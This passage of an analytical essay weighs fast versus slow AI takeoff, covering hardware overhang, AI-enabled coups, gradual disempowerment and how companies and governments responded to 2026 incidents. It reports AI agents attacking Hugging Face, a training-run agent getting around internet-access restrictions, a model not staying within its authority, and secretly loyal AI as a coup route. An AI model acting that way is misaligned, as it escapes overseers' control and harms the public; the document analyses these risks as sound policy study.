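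They suspect that small-scale cyber conflict favours the attacker. If each side has the resources to find one weakness in the defender's software, they will probably find different ones, and the attack will succeed. But a defender with enough resources can find and fix nearly all the weaknesses. Some evidence already suggests that AI makes searching on that scale possible. According to *The Epoch Brief* (2026), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI, 21 major organisations disclosed about 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026, more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview. The count does not show how many weaknesses remain, or whether attackers had already found them.

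Bostrom argued that takeoff affects the outcome. In his example, a project needs nine months to get from human level to crossover, when self-improvement takes over, and another three months to reach superintelligence. A leader with a six-month head start becomes superintelligent three months before its rival reaches crossover. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's basic model leaves out this kind of lead because it covers only whether an attack comes before a defence, not how capable each side is. They accept that the path of takeoff could matter if a more capable attacker is more likely to win.

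In their extended models, a single winner is less likely when there are many AGIs and none knows whether it is ahead. An attacker has to defeat every rival, and each extra rival is another possible attacker, so the AGIs have more reason to defend themselves than to attack. A slow takeoff could help by adding rivals, but it could also give the leader time to find out that it is ahead.

### Coups and the gradual loss of influence

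One dominant developer and many competing developers carry risks of different kinds of catastrophe. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) examines how a small group could use AI to seize power. Coups have always needed the help of people such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI can do their work, the plotters no longer need their consent. A leader could deploy AI systems loyal only to himself. Someone at a developer could give AI systems secret loyalties that persist after the army or the government adopts them. Or a few people could have exclusive access to AI that is far better at strategy, weapons design and hacking than anything their opponents have.

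A fast takeoff that leaves one project far ahead makes exclusive access much more likely. More competitors reduce the risk only if they can restrain the people plotting a coup. Two leading projects, one in the United States and one in China, may each keep the other country from dominating the world but do little to stop a coup there. A slow takeoff that produced five projects in five countries could still leave each country with a single dominant developer.

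*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) explains what could drive the gradual loss of human influence. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and customers. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less reason to consider what people want. Competition makes this hard to resist, so people can lose influence even if nobody chooses that outcome. A company that keeps people in charge of decisions may lose business to one that lets AI make them faster, and a state that protects human jobs may fear falling behind one that does not.

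The danger that people gradually lose influence is greater if there are many competitors and enough time for them to put pressure on each other. A single dominant project could in theory keep people in control, because no rival could exploit the disadvantage. But it would have to want to, and the same freedom would let it ignore everyone else. People who prefer a single winner as a way to avoid this danger are therefore relying on the winner's character.

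### How close the developers are in 2026

The leading AI developers are currently close together by public measures. Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-4 led the index for about a year after its release in March 2023. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead has changed hands 17 times since Claude 3 Opus overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median lead has lasted about seven weeks. The longest lead since GPT-4's lasted just over three months. In June 2026, ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 had overtaken GPT-5.5 Pro by one point.

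Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, had trailed the leading closed models by an average of four months since January. The gap was 8 points on the index, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer in hacking, at six to seven months according to an October analysis on Epoch's *Open-weight models* page.

The general lag may be longer too. *How far behind are open models* compared public tests with private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI acknowledges that developers can optimise their models for particular tests, which makes those models look more capable than they are.

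These figures show that no developer has a large public lead before takeoff, but not that developers would stay close during it. A company can be far ahead with a model it has not released, and seven weeks at the top may partly reflect when companies choose to release models. Developers learn from each other's publications and products, and hire each other's staff. But if AI systems inside each company start to do most of the research, much less of the progress may be public. That would weaken Kokotajlo's reason for expecting leads to shrink.

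A lead can also become more important without getting any longer. If capability doubles every seven weeks, a company with a seven-week lead has systems twice as capable as its rival's. If takeoff shortens the doubling time to one week, and each company relies on its own research, the same lead makes the leader's systems 128 times as capable as the rival's. Rivals could still close the gap by stealing the leader's models or recruiting its researchers, but they would have only a few weeks to do it.

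## Whether hardware overhang makes early progress safer

A developer's lead also depends on how much computing power it can apply once a new system works. If unused hardware accumulates before anyone finds the right software, whoever finds it can use all that hardware at once. Hardware overhang is therefore the one recurring argument in the lists that can lead someone who fears a fast takeoff to recommend developing AI sooner. In 2023, Altman gave it as one of his reasons for preferring short timelines.

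### Many copies at once

The mechanism comes from a conference paper, *Implications of a software-limited singularity* (Shulman and Sandberg, 2010), which starts from a popular argument that cheap hardware would bring human-level AI within a few decades. In *Why early singularities are softer*, a blog post about their talk, Sandberg (2010) explains that critics usually attack the step from hardware to software. Since 1970, computing capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as dramatically. One explanation is that progress depends on rare insights and serial experiments, which extra researchers can't speed up much.

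If hardware holds AI back, the first human-level system will appear when somebody first has just enough computing power to run it. Little will be left for a second copy, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software holds AI back, hardware will be powerful enough years before the software is ready. When developers find the missing insight, they can immediately run many copies, or a faster or larger version. Sandberg concluded that an early transition would start gradually and a late one would be sharp. He found it hard to see how anyone could coherently expect a late but smooth one.

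To illustrate the size of the effect, suppose a human-level AI needs a computer that costs $1 billion today, a project can spend exactly that much, and computing power per dollar doubles every two years.

| When somebody finds the software | Copies the project can run |
|---|---|
| Now | 1 |
| In 10 years | 32 |
| In 20 years | 1,024 |
| In 30 years | 32,768 |

The number of AI minds that the world's hardware could run is very uncertain. *What if you turned the world's hardware into AI minds?*, by the research group AI Impacts, compared an old estimate of the world's computing hardware, 200 exaFLOPS (2 × 10²⁰ operations a second), with published estimates of the human brain's computing power. That hardware is equivalent to 200 brains on the median brain estimate, nearly seven million on the lowest, and less than one on the highest.

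### The argument for hurrying

Getting from this mechanism to a case for early progress takes four premises:

1. Spare hardware builds up while AI waits for better software.
2. More spare hardware makes takeoff faster.
3. A faster takeoff is more dangerous.
4. Developing AI sooner uses up the spare hardware, and the time this adds to takeoff is worth more than the time it takes away beforehand.

If all four are true, moving quickly is safer, and a pause could do harm. Altman mentioned the overhang only briefly. The 2023 reconstruction of his case added that the overhang could grow later through a sudden advance in computing technology, a sudden increase in funding, or a moratorium on large training runs.

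The claim that faster is more dangerous depends on the other items on the lists, and Sandberg's reasons for it were much the same as theirs. But even someone who accepts the claim could close the gap between hardware and software by slowing hardware progress. Sandberg considered deliberately slowing Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, though he also asked who would want to. He thought removing the software limits early would be equally hard, because somebody would already have done it if it were easy. So the original argument didn't especially support AI companies, and its suggestion of slowing Moore's law would have hurt them.

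### Whether spare hardware builds up

In *Superintelligence 6*, Grace expected developers to have used up any spare hardware before AI reached human level. She argued that cheap hardware can partly replace good software, so developers would already find it worth buying for weaker systems. A large overhang is most plausible if human-level AI appears suddenly, with no earlier system having been worth the expense.

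A reader suggested that the right algorithm might be so different from earlier ones that it doesn't work at all until it suddenly does, so nobody would have had a reason to buy the hardware sooner. The reader admitted that the sudden jump in the algorithm would then need explaining. Another possibility was that a human-level AI could earn or steal the money for more computers, but that would matter much more to a tiny project than to one with a government's budget.

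Grace's objection has proved correct in one respect, since AI companies did buy enormous amounts of hardware for systems below human level. But the objection does not rule out an overhang after a pause, when the law would stop developers from using hardware they would otherwise have used.

Part of the disagreement is about what "overhang" means. AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang* defines it as a situation where there is enough hardware to run many powerful AI systems by the time somebody develops the software. *Taboo "compute overhang"* criticizes researchers' use of several definitions and proposes measuring how far developers could quickly scale up the largest training runs instead.

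On that second definition, Altman's claim looks backwards. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Sam Altman planning for AGI and beyond* objected that developers could still greatly increase their use of computing power over the next few years. If AGI came very soon, it would come when they had the most room to do so. Another commenter replied that after a ten-year delay, hardware might have improved so much that AGI could run on a small cluster or even a laptop.

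Both can be right. Suppose the largest training run costs $100 million, and a determined developer could raise $10 billion within a year. Anyone who finds the crucial method now can scale it up a hundredfold. If developers spend the next few years raising the largest run to $5 billion, the possible jump shrinks to twofold. If a moratorium then freezes the computing power used in training runs for six years, while computing power per dollar keeps doubling every two years, the possible jump grows to sixteenfold.

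In this example, a breakthrough is most dangerous at the start of the spending boom, when timelines are shortest. The overhang shrinks because developers spend heavily on systems that are not yet dangerous, and an early AGI would cut that period short. This supports using up spare hardware early but not reaching AGI early, and Altman treats the two as the same in his argument.

### Whether a pause would lead to a burst of progress

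A moratorium increases the overhang only if chips keep improving without AI developers to buy them. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* argues that they would probably improve more slowly, because AI is one of the main markets for graphics processors and the only market for some specialised AI chips. Governments could also restrict chips directly, as Ord proposed in 2026. One reader of the 2023 reconstruction thought chip factories would be easier to coordinate than software, because the factories depend on a fragile supply chain across several countries.

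AI Impacts also searched several hundred graphs of technological progress for precedents, meaning steady growth, a pause with an outside cause, and then a rapid return to the old trend. The closest match was the land speed record. The war stopped progress on the record in 1939, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Jet engines were not widely available to private buyers until after 1958. The first jet-powered car broke the record in 1963. Two years of very fast progress followed, but the record never quite caught up with its old trend and then stalled again.

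When the United States ended alcohol prohibition in 1933, people drank less than they had before it began, which does not suggest that production costs fell suddenly. Supporters of nuclear power think lighter regulation could return construction costs to their 1960s level, but they don't expect costs to drop to the level they would have reached by now had the 1960s trend continued.

AI Impacts suggests that bans tend to last longer than first intended, or to be followed by strict rules. Scientists halted experiments with recombinant DNA in 1974, for example, and replaced the ban a year later with guidelines that prohibited some experiments and restricted others. A ban also scares off investors and talented people. Investors may return quickly once it ends, but talented people would take longer.

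This is decent evidence against assuming that a burst of progress would follow a pause, but weaker evidence against the mechanism Shulman and Sandberg described, in which AI stalls because the software is hard. AI Impacts did find a technology, optical cables, that stalled for technical reasons and then caught up with its trend. Progress paused because the next generation needed three design changes at once, and it became rapid once engineers had made them. AI Impacts reasonably set this case aside because no policy caused the pause. Spare inputs did not cause the catch-up either, so the case is only a partial precedent for a late breakthrough in AI.

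### Whether using up the hardware would slow takeoff

Shulman and Sandberg's gradual case assumes that running the first human-level AI takes nearly all the hardware its developers can afford. With current methods, training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy of it. *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* estimates that if a system like today's language models reached AGI, the hardware that trained it could run millions of copies at once.

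A rough calculation shows where such numbers come from. Processing a piece of text in training takes about three times as much computation as producing one afterwards, because training also involves working back through the model to correct it. Suppose a company trains a model on 15 trillion pieces of text in 100 days. If the same machines are as efficient at running the model as they were at training it, they could produce 45 trillion pieces in the next 100 days, or about 5 million a second. At ten pieces a second for each copy, that is roughly 500,000 copies.

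An early AGI would therefore also come with a large overhang, even if its developers had used every chip they owned to train it. The companion website to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book about human extinction from AI makes this point in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*. Building AGI sooner could keep the overhang from growing but would not remove it.

It is less clear what all those copies could achieve. A commenter under *We are headed into an extreme compute overhang* argued that developers couldn't merge a million copies that had each learned a different task into one model of the same size with all their skills. Copies might also struggle to understand each other's work, just as programmers sometimes can't understand code they wrote the night before. The commenter expected major changes from a billion copies, but not one coherent superintelligence. However,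 the agents that attacked Hugging Face cooperated well enough without merging.

Better software can also multiply the number of AI copies without new hardware. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* considers a millionfold increase in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with how efficiently software uses it. That equals about six years of progress at the previous rate of roughly tenfold a year. The post suggests that this increase could turn 30,000 AIs at the level of top experts, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person, into 30 million superintelligent ones. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* points out that such progress would not have to wait for factories.

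The scope for such improvements may be large. *If Anyone Builds It* notes that a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city, while a person uses about as much as a large light bulb. An AI that needed a significant share of the world's computing power might find algorithms and chip designs that soon allowed a thousand smarter AIs to run. This is speculative, but it means that takeoff could be fast even without idle chips.

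The largest overhangs arise if software progress depends so heavily on steps done in sequence that adding researchers barely helps. In that case, adding thousands of copies of an AI researcher might not help much either. Faster hardware would let each copy think more quickly, but it would still have to wait for experiments. Someone who expects a huge overhang for Shulman and Sandberg's reason should therefore be cautious about expecting equally huge software gains from the copies, though the copies could still do a great deal of damage in other ways.

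### What a late year has to be worth

Even if early progress slows takeoff, it leaves less time before takeoff begins. Paul Christiano estimated this trade-off in a comment on Conjecture's *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), which argued against speeding up AI for such reasons. He thought it plausible that making AI look a year more advanced now would bring the end of the process forward by only half a year. Larger investments, better chips, new products and the training of new researchers also take time, so they would speed up by less than a year.

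Suppose the world has six years left before takeoff and then two years of takeoff. The acceleration changes these to five years and two and a half, so people benefit only if a year during takeoff is worth more than two years before it. More generally, if each year lost before takeoff lengthens takeoff by a fraction *c* of a year, a year during takeoff has to be worth more than 1/*c* years before it. If takeoff doesn't get any longer, no value is high enough to make up for the lost time.

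Christiano thought safety work was much more valuable in the years nearer to a catastrophe. He considered most of the safety community's work no more than a tenth as valuable as work done then, though he thought the average difference was smaller. Even so, he judged in 2023 that faster progress had probably been harmful since around GPT-3.

The break-even point explains how Christiano could hold both views. He thought the world would probably have been better off if somebody had built GPT-3 in 2010, because the years lost would have been ones in which people could do little useful safety work. Later acceleration gives up years that are already valuable. By the same reasoning, the case for hurrying should be weaker in 2026 than it was in 2023, since researchers can now study agents that plan and conceal things. Christiano allowed that he might later decide that safety work in 2023 had mattered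 too little to be worth protecting.

His estimate that half the lost time is recovered is a guess. A researcher at AI Impacts replied that preliminary, unpublished data on AI and other technologies suggested that a large advance does not slow later progress. If so, little or none of the lost time would be recovered. The researcher stressed that the dataset was small and the statistics were not rigorous.

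Conjecture objected that closing an overhang and discovering new capabilities are the same activity. Its example was chain-of-thought prompting, which means asking a model to reason step by step. Conjecture believed progress had been much slower while only a small group knew the technique. Christiano doubted this, because the technique became popular at about the time models became good enough to benefit from it.

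A more damaging objection is that impressive systems attract investment. In the same discussion, another commenter argued that closing an overhang is clearly good only if somebody would almost certainly have closed it anyway and closing it sooner has no lasting effect on later progress. If an early demonstration persuades investors to spend more, later progress may speed up instead of slowing down. One participant in the discussion of Altman's essay thought ChatGPT had done this by greatly intensifying the race between companies. Christiano included higher investment in his estimate, but it is one of the hardest parts to predict.

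The same arithmetic applies to a pause. A reader of the 2023 reconstruction guessed that better algorithms contribute about as much to progress as better chips. On that guess, a six-month pause in AI development would still let three months' worth of progress accumulate in chips, and people would lose those three months later. The pause would be a mistake only if a late month were worth more than two early ones. If weaker demand halved the rate of chip progress during the pause, the loss would be six weeks, and a late month would have to be worth more than four early ones for the pause to be a mistake. A pause that also stopped chip progress would lose no late time.

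### Whether the build-out has used up the overhang

Since 2023, Altman has tried to increase the supply of computing power. *If Anyone Builds It* argues that this exposed his worry about overhang as a hollow excuse. When Altman sought money for chip manufacturing, a commenter in the LessWrong discussion similarly suspected that Altman had found the overhang argument after deciding what he wanted to do.

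The criticism is fair, though more hardware does not increase every kind of overhang. Suppose a company owns one million chips, trains its largest model on 300,000 of them and uses the rest to serve customers. By switching all its chips to training, it could suddenly make a training run about 3.3 times as large. If it expands to ten million chips in the same proportions, that factor stays the same. But if somebody then finds the software for AGI, the company can run ten times as many copies as it could have on one million chips, assuming each copy needs the same amount of computing power.

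The build-out can therefore keep developers close to the limit of what they can train while greatly increasing the number of AIs they could run. Shulman and Sandberg were worried about the second effect. It would be smaller if the first model to reach AGI were much larger and more expensive to run, which is plausible if developers get there mostly by scaling up. Chips serving customers are not idle, but a company could move many of them to AI research within days if that became more valuable.

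Altman's essay for OpenAI, *Planning for AGI and beyond*, also contains a proposal that could increase the overhang. It suggests that the most advanced developers might at some point agree to limit how fast they increase the computing power used for new models. If chip production continued at full speed, such a limit would have some of the effect of a moratorium. OpenAI evidently did not consider this a decisive objection, since its later *AI progress and recommendations* says that safety research could help the world decide whether the whole field should slow down as AI gets closer to improving itself. A slowdown at that stage would add time when Christiano thinks it is most valuable, but unless it also covered chips, developers would end it with more hardware than they had at the start.

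## Whether institutions respond in time

A slowdown late in takeoff or a limit on chips requires someone able and willing to impose it. Most of the lists treat institutions as a reason to think a slow takeoff is safer, because governments, regulators and AI companies would have longer to act. But they might not use the extra time.

The following example uses invented numbers to separate the two. Suppose a government has a fixed chance in each year of takeoff of starting a serious effort to build controls, and the effort takes two years to produce working ones. The table shows the chance that controls are working before takeoff ends.

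| Chance of starting each year | Six-month takeoff | Three-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0% | 10% | 57% |
| 50% | 0% | 50% | Over 99% |

In the six-month takeoff, even a more willing government can't finish in time. In the ten-year takeoff, even a reluctant one will probably finish. In the three-year takeoff, about the length Davidson expects, the more willing government is five times as likely as the reluctant one to finish in time.

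### The case that institutions would act

Cotton-Barratt and Ord expected a slow takeoff to spread concern well beyond specialists. They were thinking mainly of research, but voters and officials who are worried also support regulation. One reader of the 2023 reconstruction of Altman's case expected a strong backlash. The reader argued that most people are conservative about new technologies, even if they usually tolerate them, so unusually rapid change should provoke more resistance than usual.

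A slow takeoff also gives outsiders a better chance to stop a particular project. According to KR, people would be more likely to see which projects were heading for superintelligence, and would have time to impose control on one that looked unsafe.

Regulation is usually reactive as well. The 2023 reconstruction argues that governments need time to draft, approve and introduce new rules, and that this time is most useful after very powerful systems are in use but before AGI. If a test revealed a dangerous ability, the leading developers might also react by agreeing on a short slowdown, then use it to negotiate a longer one or to make their systems safe.

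More time can also improve decisions. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* imagines the Cuban missile crisis at ten times its actual speed. It would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer Khrushchev's ultimatum. Robert Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, later wrote that a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". This is a good argument against a takeoff of weeks, but a weaker one for preferring ten years to three, since officials could deliberate for months in either case.

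### Why gradual progress may dull concern

KR accepts that a slow takeoff gives institutions a better chance to respond, but doubts that they would take it. People could come to see AI as they see nuclear power, as something that everybody knows needs extensive safety measures. That might happen after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl, or because AI had been put in charge of something essential, such as the electricity grid. KR finds it more plausible that people would get used to AI and dismiss concern as alarmist.

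People would have a reason to worry less after each more capable system that causes no catastrophe, because it is some evidence that later ones won't either. Suppose they start with a 50% chance that AI is never catastrophic, and spread the other 50% equally over the next ten steps in capability, so that each step carries a 5% risk. After nine safe steps, the chance of a catastrophe at any step has fallen from 50% to about 9%. All of that 9% falls on the tenth step, which is now almost twice as dangerous as the first one was. It would therefore be a mistake to take less care with the next system, even though people would be right to worry less overall.

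The European Union's AI Act provides a small example. According to documents that TIME obtained in 2023, OpenAI had argued against treating general-purpose systems such as GPT-3 as inherently high-risk. The text that the European Parliament approved left out earlier wording that would have treated them that way. Somebody who found this outcome reasonable pointed out that GPT-3 had been around since 2020 without major safety problems, which was true but is weak evidence about the safety of its successors.

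By the time concern returned, stopping might mean giving up too much. KR looked for technologies that people had voluntarily abandoned, and found that most had caused visible harm or offered little advantage.

| Technology | What happened | What giving it up involved |
|---|---|---|
| DDT and similar pesticides | They nearly wiped out several bird species, including the bald eagle | The harm was visible and continuing |
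| Chemical weapons | Armies largely abandoned them | They work badly against a prepared army |
| Nuclear weapons | South Africa, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up their arsenals | The major nuclear powers have always kept enough to deter an attack |
| Airships | They disappeared after the *Hindenburg* and other accidents | Aeroplanes were already replacing them |
| Unsafe medicines | Recalls are common and follow new evidence quickly | It is unclear how many recalls made much difference to patients |

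A reader suggested adding human cloning and human genetic engineering. KR agreed that these cases were different, because people had held back before anything went wrong, and wondered whether biology has an unusually cautious culture. The two cases are the best counterexamples to KR's pessimism. However, nobody's job or company depended on human cloning when people decided against it, so these cases support restricting AI early, before takeoff has made everyone rely on it.

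Unemployment could make matters worse. If AI becomes competitive with people at most tasks well before it is superhuman, many people could lose their jobs during a slow takeoff. KR notes that mass unemployment has often led to unrest, and some people link the Arab Spring to youth unemployment. Redistributing income might ease the transition, but KR would still expect some instability. Angry voters might demand strict limits on AI, or bring down the governments negotiating them. KR concludes that specific organisations and policies may not survive the upheaval, so people who have thought about the underlying problems could be more useful than any plan they write now.

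People might also hand decisions over to the systems they were supposed to supervise. KR compares a chess player, who suspects a trap when a much stronger opponent seems to blunder, with a calculator user, who rarely checks the sums by hand. If people come to treat capable AI like a calculator, a longer takeoff gives them more time to get out of the habit of checking its work.

KR finds a similarly mixed record in international cooperation. Treaties made the nuclear arms race cheaper, though it is unclear whether they made nuclear war much less likely. Regulation dealt with acid rain but has not prevented massive change to the global environment.

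### One clear threshold or a long climb

One of KR's arguments is that institutions could do better in a fast takeoff. The first nuclear explosion and the start of CERN's collider were each a definite moment at which something terrible might happen, and people examined the danger beforehand. The physicists concluded that a self-sustaining reaction in the atmosphere was unlikely, and CERN's reviewers found no basis for any conceivable threat. KR guesses that people would halt a single AI project that posed an equally obvious danger, provided that the argument was easy to follow and nobody could readily show that the risk was tiny.

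Both reviews gave a reassuring answer, so neither shows whether anyone would have stopped after a worrying one. KR admits this and adds that "unlikely" is an uncomfortable word to rely on when the atmosphere is at stake. The argument also assumes that people can recognize the threshold in advance, as they can with a scheduled bomb test. But a company could begin a sudden takeoff with a training run that looked much like the previous one.

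Developers can also set their own thresholds when AI capabilities improve gradually. OpenAI's safety framework includes a "Critical" level of hacking ability. In August 2026 the company announced that it could not rule out that its unreleased model GPT-6 Astra had reached this level, and it paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 1 September it confirmed that Astra had reached the level, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026), and it reserved the full hacking abilities for a small group of testers. Two days later it began releasing a restricted version. The threshold led to a closer check and some restrictions even though progress was gradual, but it did not stop the release.

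KR considers the Asilomar conference, where scientists agreed to limit their recombinant DNA experiments, the most successful precedent. The scientists acted without waiting for an accident, but their field was fairly small and genetic engineering was not yet a large business. If AI was ever at a comparable stage, that was years ago.

### What Covid suggests

In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano predicted that incredibly powerful AI would arrive in a world where strange things were already happening and "probably everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky replied in 2021 that the world was, in a sense, freaking out about Covid then, yet the US drug regulator was still working at its leisurely pace and nobody was rushing to build more vaccine factories now that rich countries had most of their doses. He said politicians weren't even discussing the measures that safety advocates would have taken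 immediately. He thought these advocates enjoyed imagining a crisis that would prove them right and suddenly get all their favourite policies considered.

Yudkowsky said this was not an argument about fast or slow takeoff as such. But if institutions react to the wrong things, or hardly react at all, they could waste the time in a ten-year takeoff as easily as in a short one.

He also doubted that governments respond to disasters in proportion to their size. If a small plane flown into a building had killed 100 people before the attacks of 11 September 2001, governments would not necessarily have done a thirtieth of what they did after the attacks. A commenter gave the real example of EgyptAir Flight 990, on which 217 people died in 1999. The commenter described it as a deliberate crash by the first officer, and the reaction was tiny compared with the reaction to the 2001 attacks. If AI accidents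 work the same way, a slow takeoff could bring a dozen moderate accidents without provoking the response that one large accident would.

Christiano answered the broader claim that bureaucracy would keep AI from transforming the economy, but did not address the Covid example itself. He thought it unlikely that every country would refuse to build things. He also expected the situation to be much clearer six months before the end, whether or not anyone had won a bet about it. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic about other people's ability to notice.

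Christiano also thought a hard takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to what it could do, and later became willing. This creates a difficulty for his own side, because a government that banned this use of AI for five years and then gave in could turn a slow takeoff into a fast one. Institutions that impose a restriction therefore have to keep it up or replace it with something better.

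People who drew lessons from the pandemic disagreed about which kind of AI takeoff it resembled. *Possible takeaways from the coronavirus pandemic for slow AI takeoff* appeared while the crisis was still unfolding. Its author said in the comments that the response during 2020 was most like a takeoff lasting months, and that preparation before 2020 was the better guide to a slow one. On that reading, the failure to prepare is the worrying part, because it came after several recent epidemics and expert warnings about the next one.

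One participant in the discussion blamed the failures on novelty. In a local epidemic, a country short of masks could presumably buy them from somewhere without the disease, but that no longer worked when the disease was everywhere. Another thought the failures had been obvious in advance and easy to prevent. The first explanation leaves more hope for a slow takeoff, because gradual problems would give institutions some practice. If the second is right, institutions already had enough practice and didn't use it.

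*How humanity would respond to slow takeoff* objects that the earlier posts were written too soon to judge the whole response to Covid-19. The objection is fair, because countries began authorising fully tested vaccines about 11 months after scientists published the virus's genome, much faster than usual. Much of that time went into finding out whether the vaccines worked, though Yudkowsky complained that designing one took a day and bureaucracy took up the rest.

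Another participant in these debates argued that Covid also showed how wary people are of new technology. The same wariness has held back nuclear power and genetic engineering, so it might slow AI too. Yudkowsky answers that regulators can keep AI from building houses or driving cars for years, but their rules mostly apply to products. In his scenario, the dangerous system is a prototype that no one submits for approval. The incidents of 2026 support him on this point, since several began with models that companies were still testing.

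### What companies and governments did in 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it did not have a significant lead over its competitors. This kind of race pressure makes people doubt voluntary promises.

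Six months later, after the summer's break-ins, Anthropic and OpenAI both paused some of their work anyway. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week halt to some of the reinforcement learning (training by reward) for its latest models. OpenAI also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company halted external tests of its models' hacking skills and stopped using its riskier training environments for several weeks.

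On 20 September, after OpenAI's first pause, an agent in a training run got around another restriction on internet access. The company then announced it would pause all other training, testing and tool use for its most capable models, as Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of its authority.

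These decisions are evidence against the idea that companies would dismiss every warning. They cost money, and OpenAI's second pause was much broader than its first. But each company chose for itself when to stop, and OpenAI will also decide when its safeguards are good enough to restart. The August pauses lasted only weeks, and the two rivals held back at about the same time, so neither fell far behind. Nobody yet knows whether either company would pause for a year if the other did not.

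Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, tried to address this in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Anthropic committed to the evaluators unilaterally, and Altman promised to match it. Coordinating the pace would lengthen takeoff the most, but no company can do it alone. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied a few days later that an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

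The US government changed course quickly, at least in public. In mid-September President Trump rejected AI guardrails, claiming that the only one needed was a strong and smart president. By 25 September his administration had announced a channel for discussing AI incidents with China and a regular dialogue, with the next exchange due by November. On 29 September he and the heads of six technology companies signed an accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight. In *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord* (2026), the Associated Press described it as an agreement to "self-police". The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton in charge of a new "Super Intelligence Force".

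This was faster than one would expect from Yudkowsky's account of Covid, and it resembles KR's Chernobyl route, in which a serious but limited accident changes attitudes. But the measures that came quickly were the weak ones. The channel with China for discussing incidents could matter a great deal in a crisis, but it does not oblige either country to slow down.

### How long a law takes

The European Union's binding rules took much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The Commission's powers to enforce the Act's rules on general-purpose models, the kind behind ChatGPT, began on 2 August 2026, about five years and three months later. By coincidence, that was 13 days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack on Hugging Face.

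The table shows when responses would arrive if work on them began on the first day of takeoff and took as long as some real responses did.

| Response | Time taken | Six-month takeoff | Three-year takeoff | Ten-year takeoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU powers, from the proposal | 5 years 3 months | 4 years 9 months after the end | 2 years 3 months after the end | 53% of the way through |
| EU powers, from ChatGPT's release | 3 years 8 months | 3 years 2 months after the end | 8 months after the end | 37% of the way through |
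| First fully tested Covid vaccines, from the genome | 11 months | 5 months after the end | 31% of the way through | 9% of the way through |
| White House accord, from OpenAI's discovery | 10 weeks | 39% of the way through | 6% of the way through | 2% of the way through |

A law passed on the EU's schedule would be useless in the first two takeoffs unless legislators had started years before. In the three-year takeoff, only an emergency effort or a voluntary agreement would come in time. The ten-year takeoff would leave almost five years to enforce the law.

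Some of the EU's delay was deliberate, since the AI Act gave companies time to comply. A frightened parliament could move faster. The EU passed its Digital Omnibus on AI about eight months after it was proposed in November 2025, though the changes were mainly meant to give companies more time, and they included postponing the duties on high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028.

Rules can also be out of date by the time they take effect. The Commission wrote its proposal 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and legislators had to add the provisions on general-purpose models later. If takeoff made technology advance ten times as fast as usual, five years and three months would bring more than 50 years' worth of progress, and the rules would be as outdated as a computer law from the mid-1970s is today.

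*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* recommends starting work on some institutions before takeoff, including agreements to share power afterwards, which would be hard to negotiate once one party was clearly ahead. It also suggests removing rules that needlessly make it hard for governments to use advanced AI, so that officials can work faster when they need to. AI could draft and check legislation in hours, but elected representatives would still have to understand it before voting.

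KR's warning that detailed policies may soon become irrelevant is a reason to prepare general powers now, such as the power to inspect a developer or halt a training run, and leave the technical details until later. The EU has already spent five years establishing its new powers, so the Commission could use them from the first day if takeoff began next month and lasted only six months. However, they mainly cover models that companies offer on the European market and would help much less with a prototype in an American laboratory.

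## Items counted twice and causes mistaken for effects

The lists have separate entries for warning signs, research time and institutional response, but all three partly describe what happens after people see an AI system go wrong. An accident that alarms a government, for example, also gives safety researchers something to study. Someone who counts the entries as three advantages of a slow takeoff may be counting one advantage several times.

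An author double-counts when two items on a list raise or lower the risk through the same sequence of causes and effects. *Multi-criteria analysis*, the British government's 2009 manual on comparing options by several criteria, warns that double-counted effects are likely to get more weight than they deserve. Appraisals of transport schemes, for example, sometimes record both the number of accidents prevented and the money saved by preventing them. Both figures are informative, but a planner who adds both to a scheme's score counts each prevented accident twice.

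### Steps on one path

The main path on the lists starts with a slower takeoff, which gives people longer to live with precursor systems. Some of those systems misbehave visibly. Researchers then learn how to build safer ones, and governments restrict the dangerous ones, and both make a catastrophe less likely. A reader of one of the 2023 posts drew the government branch with arrows, from slower takeoff to warning shots, better governance and less pressure to rush. (The person they were answering accepted the path, but expected the extra time for competition to do more harm than the better governance did good.)

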